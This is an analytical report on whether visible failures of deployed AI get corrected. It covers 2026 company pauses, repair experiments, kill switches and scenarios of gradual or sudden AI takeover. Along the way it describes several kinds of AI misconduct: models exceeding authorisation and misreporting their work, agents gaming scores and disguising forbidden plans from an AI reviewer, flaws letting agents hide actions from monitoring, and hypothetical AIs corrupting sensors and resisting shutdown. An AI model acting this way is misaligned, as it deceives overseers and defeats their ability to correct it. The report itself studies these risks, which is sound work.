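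Outsiders could do little to check whether OpenAI was right to restart training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but the two groups had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

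In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorisation or tell users accurately what it had done. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the new model makes better slides and spreadsheets and beats Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. Neither claim addresses the problems OpenAI cited when it shelved 6.1.

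In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. After its own break-ins came to light, it nevertheless halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August. A longer delay followed three months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes steps the company has taken on its own, including moving the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, from November to January.

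| Company | What it stopped | Duration | What followed or continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | GPT-6 Astra released from 3 September |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Claude Opus 5.5 released 22 September |
| OpenAI | Training and much internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
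| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra released 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research continues |

Amodei writes that no incident caused the November delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of general caution than of how Anthropic responds to a visible failure. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

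The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, on Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its 26 October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. An earlier delay may have been a larger sacrifice. The same post cites Amodei, who wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

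Six weeks is also a short delay given how fast the work now moves. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of a year at that speed would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old one. Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though some of the rise may be due to index funds having to buy the stock that day.

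### Rivals and governments

On 12 September, Amodei published the first part of his essay, which called for a slower pace. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Turning that agreement into a joint slowdown has been much harder.

One obstacle is that a court might treat competitors as a cartel if they agree among themselves to slow down. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News. It also reports that the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as companies proved their safeguards worked. They didn't specify what role governments would play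 or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, if Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost, has the count right. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that AI could not be built safely. He also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that bound everybody. The answer would show whether rivals are the real obstacle to a pause or one of several reasons for carrying on.

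The American government's main response so far is the White House accord of 29 September, which six technology companies signed voluntarily and nobody can enforce in court. On 3 December officials and the signatories agreed on deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These standards are meant to keep models out of systems they aren't authorized to enter, a problem the summer's break-ins exposed. That is some progress in five months, and the deadlines will let people see which companies meet them. But the companies will hire their own auditors, and the accord gives no official the power to order a model withdrawn.

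Amodei wants Congress to go further, including by requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. A legal requirement would solve the cartel problem and bind the companies that don't volunteer, at least in the United States. The White House has set up a line to China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful for noticing a failure but doesn't require anyone to stop.

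Voluntary promises have already weakened. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. According to thezvi, the companies are doing good things here, but the promise "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because full access is expensive and would expose trade secrets.

### How much the pauses show

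After warning shots in 2026, companies interrupted valuable work within weeks and admitted that their models had misbehaved, and OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This contradicts the prediction that people will ignore every warning shot. Yudkowsky and Soares accurately described the response up to August 2025, but a year later the incidents had real victims and the response was stronger, which is how Carlsmith's feedback is supposed to work.

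The remedies only partly fit Karnofsky's story, in which companies train the AI until the symptom disappears and so teach it to hide. OpenAI used its September pause mostly to improve containment and monitoring, which is safer because neither trains a model to hide anything. But the model might still try to get out, and OpenAI itself judged when the containment was good enough. In the slowdown branch of *AI 2027*, people outside the company share in the decision and OpenBrain returns to older models, whereas OpenAI went back to its newest models after 11 days.

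These cases were also easy tests of whether a company will change course, because the harm was limited and the companies could afford the delays. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion. They paused training, tests and an unreleased model, and customers kept the products they were paying for. No company withdrew a model that its customers had come to depend on, which correction would require in the case at the start of this report.

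A company that would never withdraw a misaligned model it had deployed at scale might still have paused its research for two weeks in 2026. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a company would withdraw the model. If a company that would withdraw it was certain to pause, and one that wouldn't had an 80% chance of pausing, then seeing the pause raises that probability only to about 56%. A worse incident would give companies and governments a stronger reason to act. But it may also come when more of the economy depends on the model, and then a two-week pause in research will no longer be enough.

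## Whether deployed systems can be repaired or replaced

Suppose the model's maker, its customers and the government in the opening case now agree to stop the false reports and accept that doing so will be expensive. They could retrain the model, return to an older one, buy a competitor's, or switch the model off without replacing it.

### What each remedy needs

Retraining disrupts customers least, because they keep the product. But the maker needs a way to score the model's work that catches the fault, or training will reward the fault again. Unauthorised use of a password is fairly easy to detect, since system logs record it. Exaggeration in a research report is much harder to detect, and a grader who misses it will give the report high marks. Greenblatt tried to manage the overselling without retraining, using instructions and AI reviewers tailored to the problem. In the Redwood Research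 post, he estimates that this fixed about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of a related one. He thinks a general-purpose version that didn't rely on his judgement would have done worse.

Returning to an older model is quicker, but it only helps if the older model lacks the fault. Judging by Greenblatt's experience, a firm that went back from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5 to reduce cheating would get more unfinished work. The older model would also be less capable, so people would have to do some of the work themselves or leave it undone.

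Switching to a competitor's model helps only if that model has different faults. Greenblatt expects most of what he saw in Anthropic's models to hold for other companies' models. Some people have told him that OpenAI's programming tool Codex oversells its work less but is less competent at loosely specified tasks. The break-ins of summer 2026 involved models from both companies. The competitor would also need enough spare computing power to take on several thousand firms at once.

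Switching off every copy of the model is certain to stop the false reports, but customers also lose its good work.

### The case for trial and error

Some alignment researchers expect AI developers to learn from their failures, much as engineers learn from bridge collapses. They argue that most failures will be survivable, and that developers will therefore probably get many attempts, because no single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models need enormous investment and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been smooth.

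The same researchers expect each well-behaved model to help supervise its successor, which will be less capable than its supervisor during most of training and only slightly more capable at the end. They argue, as in a proof by induction, that if the first model is well behaved and each model can pass good behaviour on to the next, the whole series will be well behaved.

The first part of that argument fails in the case at the start of this report, because an obviously misaligned model is a poor supervisor for its successor. The developers would have to start again from an older model that they trust, which would leave a wider capability gap between supervisor and successor. It is also unclear whether passing on good behaviour gets harder with each generation. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, which could mean that the gaps between generations are widening.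 But indexes that combine many benchmark scores have risen roughly linearly, which suggests that the gaps are steady. Neither trend directly measures how hard it is to supervise a more capable system.

A more serious objection is that a misaligned model could do permanent harm long before it could seize power. If developers use it to design and train its successor, it could pass its aims on and leave any takeover to that model or a later one. Unlike a bridge collapse, this failure might leave nothing for anyone to learn from.

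Karnofsky, who wrote the story of companies stumbling into catastrophe, has also described how they might avoid it with some luck and fairly basic measures, which he calls "success without dignity". He gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and nobody has a surprising new insight. In his account, developers train watchdog AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, try hard to provoke bad behaviour before release, and perhaps train models on their own internal states. This gives them AIs of roughly human ability that behave well enough to use widely.

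Once aligned AIs greatly outnumber misaligned ones, they can help people set standards, watch for dangerous systems and suppress them. That makes misaligned AIs rarer still, so the advantage could reinforce itself. Karnofsky expects the effort to look terrible up close, with many good measures left unused, but thinks it could still work, just as a mosquito net with holes can still prevent malaria. He concedes that misaligned AIs might cause a catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered.

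In the opening case, misaligned AIs start out as the majority, since thousands of firms run copies of one faulty model. A maker that hosts all the copies could change that very quickly by replacing them with a single update, but an update that introduced a new fault would spread just as fast. Conditions have also become less favourable since Karnofsky wrote. The most capable models were then trained with very little reinforcement learning, which he considered a good sign, although he guessed that its use would grow. Greenblatt now blames the overselling mainly on reinforcement learning.

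### How a repair can favour hidden faults

As Greenblatt warned, a company that tests its repairs and keeps the ones that pass can select for hidden faults as well as for sound models. Suppose each attempt at retraining has a 20% chance of producing a sound model, a 70% chance of producing one with visible faults, and a 10% chance of producing one whose faults never appear in the company's tests. The company discards every visibly faulty model and tries again until one passes. Out of 100 attempts, 30 models would pass, and 10 of those would have hidden faults. Testing therefore cuts the chance of a misaligned model from 80% to about 33%, but it raises the chance of a hidden fault from 10% to about 33%. Repeating the same tests won't reduce that chance.

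The company would need some other kind of evidence, perhaps from a tool that reads the model's internal states. But if the tool flags deception and the company trains the model until the tool stops flagging it, the company may get an honest model or one that the tool can't read. So a company could be confident that its model is misaligned and still have no safe way to repair it.

Customers' complaints may push companies towards a riskier kind of repair. If a model oversells its work in real projects, training it on real projects might help, and Greenblatt expects companies to do this. But the model might then learn to care about long-term results in the world, including whether anyone ever discovers that it cheated. He thinks this is one way a habit of seeking apparent success could become a motive for taking control.

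### Ten known faults and the AIs that repaired them

The strongest evidence that developers can repair known faults comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten faults, one at a time, with five agents working in parallel on each. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received the model's scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results but never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's answers.

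Four of the ten faults concern honesty: deception, concealing uncertainty, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support). Two others let outsiders misdirect a model, through disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) or through instructions hidden in the material it is working on. The rest are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

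For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

**closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)**

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests of the same fault. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only one version of the fault. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

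For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on an extra test the agents had not worked on. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But a significant improvement can leave much of a fault in place. In the sycophancy runs that compared versions of the set-up, the full version closed only about 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 in total, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the humans couldn't see how an idea scored and then improve it, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts,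 and the highest of that many noisy scores is usually partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It is better evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent, than that they have better ideas than people.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled repairing a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised that version's score in simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This supports the optimists' hope that a model can help align a stronger successor, though the score covers only the same ten faults.

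In all these experiments, people already knew what the fault was and had a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some faults will be too new or too rare to have a test, which leaves the agents without a score to improve. Other faults might appear only after days of work, which would make each attempt slow. They also did not check whether a repair survives a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The opening case is relatively favourable because customers have already seen the false reports and could help write tests for them, but those tests would not show whether the model had a fault that no customer had noticed.

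Monitoring found that the agents doing the repairs cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

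### Handing safety research to AIs

Greenblatt writes in an appendix to his post that the current plan for making much more capable AI safe relies on AIs to do much of the research. Developers would first automate large parts of safety research, probably in a great hurry, and might soon after hand nearly all of it to AIs. The hope is that the first AIs given this work will be sound and competent enough to improve their successors, and that those will do the same for the next generation.

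Greenblatt thinks the misalignment he has seen makes such a handover unsafe. Deciding how to align a far more capable system is open-ended, confusing work on which experts disagree, and current models oversell their results most on that kind of work. Humans could receive enormous amounts of sloppy research that looks good and be unable to tell how little of it is right, a future he calls "Slopolis". When he wrote the post, he thought this was more likely than widespread, blatant cheating around the time AIs fully automate AI research. Slopolis could arise without the AIs having a hostile plan, and they may not even know that their work is poor.

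Market pressure will probably correct some of the faults in deployed systems, since customers don't want false reports. But companies can fix the faults that customers notice and leave those that appear in research few people can judge. Work on making AI more capable is often easier to check than safety research, so AIs may speed it up more. The people trying to repair the systems would then fall further behind.

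A team can also be misled by well-meaning AIs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody detects, leaving aside sabotage and the possibility that no solution exists. A team misled by such research would confidently deploy a misaligned model that it could have withheld had it known that alignment had failed. Chen's experiment largely avoids this problem because it uses tests chosen in advance to judge whether a repair has worked, so its success provides little evidence about research that has no such tests.

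### Switching off a model that firms depend on

If repair fails, people can still try to switch the model off, which can happen quickly when the maker hosts it. In 2026, the American government used export control rules to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic couldn't separate American users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government was worried about hackers misusing Mythos, rather than about misalignment. By November, Anthropic was releasing new versions of both models.

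The order worked, but it was crude and cut off British users without warning. Both models were new, so customers had had little time to reorganise their work around them. A firm that loses its model will slow down if it still employs people who can do the work by hand, but it may be unable to do the work at all if it has let them go. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt business operations overnight and cause economic harm if somebody triggered it too readily. ITPro also reports that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few models, partly because they can't afford a wide range of alternatives. Substitutes would be far harder to find if thousands of firms needed them at once than if only one did.

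Members of Congress from both parties have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the leading companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models in a catastrophic emergency, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it had stalled by late September, The Indian Express reported in *What is a kill switch* (2026).

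A switch is also useless if nobody knows when to use it. Kill switches are standard in refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026). Sabotage by an AI is harder to identify than a hazard in a refinery. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). OpenAI now tells its staff to pause an agent that sets off an alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

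### Copies beyond recall

A developer can repair or replace only the copies of a model that it controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model after the developer withdraws it, and can ignore any later repair. Shutting down a copy on someone else's machine requires remote access, according to Mondaq, and the owner may have blocked it. A developer that keeps its weights secret could also lose control of the model if someone stole the weights or the model copied itself to outside machines.

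National borders add to the difficulty. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. One objection to such a switch is that it would not stop superintelligences built in America, as in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

Cutting the electricity to a misaligned AI may not work quickly, even within one country. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, where cutting the power would be most useful. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. Officials might also struggle to locate the system. Backup power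 could keep it running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues also find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to do it.

If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be desperate. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States might in theory carry out alone and at short notice. Nuclear explosions at high altitude could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But shielding makes the effect very uncertain, and the attack would wreck infrastructure people need and might start a nuclear war. Shutting down the internet could slow the AI's spread, but the network has too many alternative routes for a shutdown to be complete,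 and essential services depend on it. Specialised AI programs could hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power, but these are still speculative and might themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that countries need to coordinate and plan before a crisis. One possible preparation is a chip that stops working without a valid licence, which the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024. Withholding the licence would stop an AI from using the chip, wherever the chip was. But the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all such chips, and to harden it against an AI trying to get round it.

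## How control can be lost for good while the failure is in plain view

A kill switch or a chip licence only helps people who still have the power to use it, and they might lose that power without any AI taking them by surprise. In several accounts of how this could happen, people know their AI systems are faulty and fix every fault they find, yet still lose the ability to steer their civilisation.

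### Fixing what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that an AI catastrophe would probably look different from the common picture of one hostile system outwitting its makers and quickly overpowering everybody else. His argument starts from a limit on trial and error, which works only on goals that somebody can measure fairly soon. An AI can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but it can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching measurable goals, so progress on goals that are hard to measure falls further behind.

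People therefore give AIs proxies for what they really want. Companies aim for profit and police forces aim for fewer complaints. When a proxy goes wrong, people notice, improve it and add a few restrictions. This report's opening case is at that stage, since the maker can penalise its model whenever a customer discovers that "finished" work was half done. But as the economy becomes more complex, improving the proxies becomes too hard for people, and they give that job to AIs that have measurable targets of their own. Eventually companies make most of their profits by manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing, and the police keep complaints down by hiding their failures. Anyone who attempts a large reform then faces opposition from millions of systems, each pursuing a simple target.

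Many people in this story sense that something has gone wrong, but there may never be a time when everyone agrees. People do get richer for a while, and informed observers can reasonably doubt whether the AIs' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Some states slow down anyway, and quickly fall behind economically and militarily. So the individual faults may be visible failures in this report's sense while people still dispute whether control has been lost overall.

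*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, also by Christiano, follows the repairs more closely. The failure is "outer" because the AIs faithfully pursue what their training rewarded, but people rewarded the wrong thing. AIs in this story design factories, manage investments and plan for drone wars. People can no longer judge the work by inspecting it, so they judge it by its results, some of which are false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the messages coming out of it so that all seems well.

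People can fix each of these faults. They penalise the adviser when the fraud comes to light, correct the audit, and check on the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and install hundreds of cameras, so disabling one achieves nothing. When criminals' drones threaten to steal and kidnap, new regulations make attacks traceable to whoever is responsible. Few people understand how the regulations work, but everyone can see that they are safe.

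These repairs do make people safer for a while. They also train the AIs to ensure that nobody reports a problem, which is slightly different from ensuring that there isn't one. The difference hardly matters while people understand the sensors that produce the reports, but later AIs design and build most of the sensors. People train other AIs as watchdogs, but these can always find something alarming to report, and people lose the ability to tell real warnings from false ones. When people take a factory apart, they find components whose purpose they can't work out. In the end, the AIs seize or destroy the sensors, replace the data with reports that everything is perfect, and stop or kill anybody who tries to intervene.

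For part of this time, people could still have shut everything down. They understood enough to leave the new factories idle while experts investigated. But a country that did this alone would have become militarily irrelevant, and its AIs could show it convincing forecasts of this. Countries were then in the same position as the company that fears a less careful rival, but with their own defence at stake. Life was also pleasant, with new homes, good products and better health, so the case for stopping depended on a danger that nobody could demonstrate.

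Christiano wrote this story as a pessimistic exercise. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he actually expects. He places it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He doubts a real society would be so unified, and thinks a likely alternative is that AIs commit fraud and theft much earlier and the means of correcting them break down. The story also leaves out the large amount of alignment research that AIs would be helping with, which might succeed. He expects some researchers, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to find it very implausible that AIs would keep caring about good reports instead of picking up some other goal in training. He thinks other goals would lead to a similar story, usually with an earlier failure.

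The story is also less plausible if an AI inspector can give people clear evidence of danger. An inspector that people reward for finding danger has a strong incentive to expose what the other AIs are doing. Christiano answers that it couldn't demonstrate the danger in a way people would understand. That would have to be true of almost every dangerous plan, since one clear demonstration might be enough to justify a joint halt. Inspectors are more likely to have this problem as the number of AIs grows. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agrees with a listener that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each.

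### Institutions that stop needing people

The AIs in Christiano's stories eventually act against people, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. In their account, the economy, culture and the state serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas. An institution that can't function without people has to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative, even if its leaders care little about them. If AI can do all these jobs better or more cheaply, institutions no longer have that reason to look after people.

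In the economy, AIs first replace workers and then the managers who make decisions. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and businesses gain less by making what people want. In culture, AI-written material crowds out human work, and some of it exploits human weaknesses. The state could become an efficient bureaucracy that AIs run and citizens can't influence. A government funded by taxes on automated companies doesn't depend on its citizens' wages, and one with automated police doesn't depend on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

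People normally use one of these institutions to correct another, as when they elect a government to restrain companies or campaign in the press against a bad government. Kulveit and colleagues think this may fail because the losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation have money for lobbying and advertising, and a public that gets its news and advice from AIs may see less reason to restrict them. Noticing the problem doesn't remove competitive pressure, because a firm that keeps its human staff out of principle will charge more than a rival that doesn't.

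Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people lose most of their share of power but might still live comfortably, perhaps more comfortably than today. Under absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows the economic part of this path in a flowchart that runs from more capable AI to its wide use, then to mass unemployment, and finally to people who can't afford to survive. A government could prevent that last step by paying everyone an income, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

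All of this could happen without misaligned AI in the sense used here, because each system might do exactly what its owner asked. Misalignment makes it worse, because firms like those in the opening case may keep depending on a model they know lies to them.

Critics have paid less attention to this argument than to the sudden-takeover one. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Past resistance to new technology suggests otherwise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise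 than the machine-breakers were.

Jedlička also expects the process to differ between countries and sometimes reverse. The European Union's strong employment protection and social security might slow it or soften its effects, and so might the Chinese Communist Party's ability to tightly control how companies deploy AI. He thinks the worst disruption, the "social singularity" of his title, might come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI, before it exists.

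Jedlička is probably right that the gradual account is too smooth. Disempowerment can be global and permanent only if opposition fails everywhere, which makes it less likely than a simple extrapolation suggests. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters had that leverage in 2023, and people would gradually lose it in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, when the harm is smaller and fewer people feel it. Jedlička also notes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends its expansion. Even a country that succeeded in slowing down would fall behind the others, like Christiano's cautious states.

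### When a slow decline ends suddenly

A gradual loss of control can also lead to a sudden one. The second half of *What failure looks like* describes AIs that seek influence for its own sake. Such an AI would do well in training, since performing well gets it deployed and trusted. At first these AIs provide useful services and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company runs off with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to stop people from shutting it down.

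People in this story broadly understand the danger, but they can't measure it and the remedies are expensive, so they wait for a clear warning shot. If they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

At some point society becomes so dependent on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking AIs then have less to gain by behaving well. Christiano expects the collapse to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest. A few systems fail, and their failure puts others into conditions they never met in training, so those fail too. Social conflict could therefore start the collapse as well as stop the spread of AI, which is a reason to be wary of treating it as a safeguard, as some readers of Jedlička's argument might.

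The same thing could happen without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They would probably panic and try to respond, but their response would depend on the same machines.

In the darker branch of *AI 2027* and in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, humans lose control much faster, mostly to one or a few superhuman systems. Christiano objects mainly to the speed. He expects society to use AI widely before the crisis, but if capabilities rose fast enough, the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory. The researchers who put their hopes in trial and error also expect gradual progress. Neither view will be very reassuring to someone who expects AI to speed up AI research sharply.

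Because this report is about widely deployed AI, the gradual routes are more relevant, but the fast one is still possible. For example, while thousands of firms argue with the maker about false reports, the maker might be using an unreleased model to design its successor.

### The last chance to act can come early

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. Whether control ends slowly or suddenly, that day could come years before AIs hold any political power.

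Kokotajlo gives three hypothetical examples. In the first, a laboratory has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to build and release their own. If there is no time to persuade them not to, the outcome is already settled, even if the AIs then need years to conquer the world. In the second, weaker AIs are spreading through the economy and improving faster than safety techniques, and they make so much money that nobody can win the political fight to slow down. People wish they had built a movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it makes public debate so tribal that no government can take the risk seriously.

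The example of AIs spreading through the economy is closest to the opening case, where each new customer adds to the opposition to withdrawing the model.

The last chance to prevent a permanent loss of control can come long before the loss itself. Suppose people will lose control of a series of models in 36 months unless somebody intervenes. If rivals need 12 months to agree on a halt and researchers then need 18 months to repair the models, the effort has to begin by month 6. Nothing dramatic happens that month, and the AIs have no more power than they had the month before. If faster progress brings the loss of control forward by six months, the effort has to begin today.

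Real deadlines are less exact. Kokotajlo allows that influence might fade over several years, and that the fading may already have begun. In that case, late action might still save something. He has since proposed a plan for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which suggests he thinks there is still time for a large intervention.

Christiano described the later stage in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could clearly stop them from going back. Counting the AIs, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back.

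### What would make the loss permanent

In the past, people who lost everything to a conqueror could still hope that he would die, quarrel with his generals or lose a war. Control can be lost for good only to a regime without those weaknesses. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest account of how such a regime could exist. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

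They first argue that a regime could preserve its values exactly. Written laws leave gaps, and each generation fills them differently. An AI's mind can be stored whole, with digital error correction protecting the copy, and people or other AIs can consult it about cases nobody foresaw.

An example shows how strong this protection is. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies of a trillion-bit file, and each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping on any given day. A single unprotected copy would pick up about a million errors on the first day. But if a program compares the nine copies every night and resets each bit to the majority version, an error survives only when at least five copies of the same bit flip on the same day. If the flips are independent, the chance of even one surviving error in a billion years is about 1 in 20,000. The flips would not be independent if a disaster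 hit all nine copies at once, so the regime would keep the copies far apart.

The next step is harder, because an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The regime could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision and frequently reset the AIs that do routine work. It could ask many AIs with slightly different experiences the same question and follow the majority. If a line of thought kept leading AIs away from the original values, the regime could prevent them from pursuing it, even if that meant giving up philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

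Finally, the regime must be able to stop anyone else from overthrowing it. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that the regime starts with uncontested economic and military dominance and wants to keep it. It could then build loyal AIs that far outnumber everyone else, and watch the rest closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving to settle other parts of space. Natural disasters would rarely threaten the regime. The worst would mainly block out the sun for a few years, and a prepared AI civilisation could use other energy sources.

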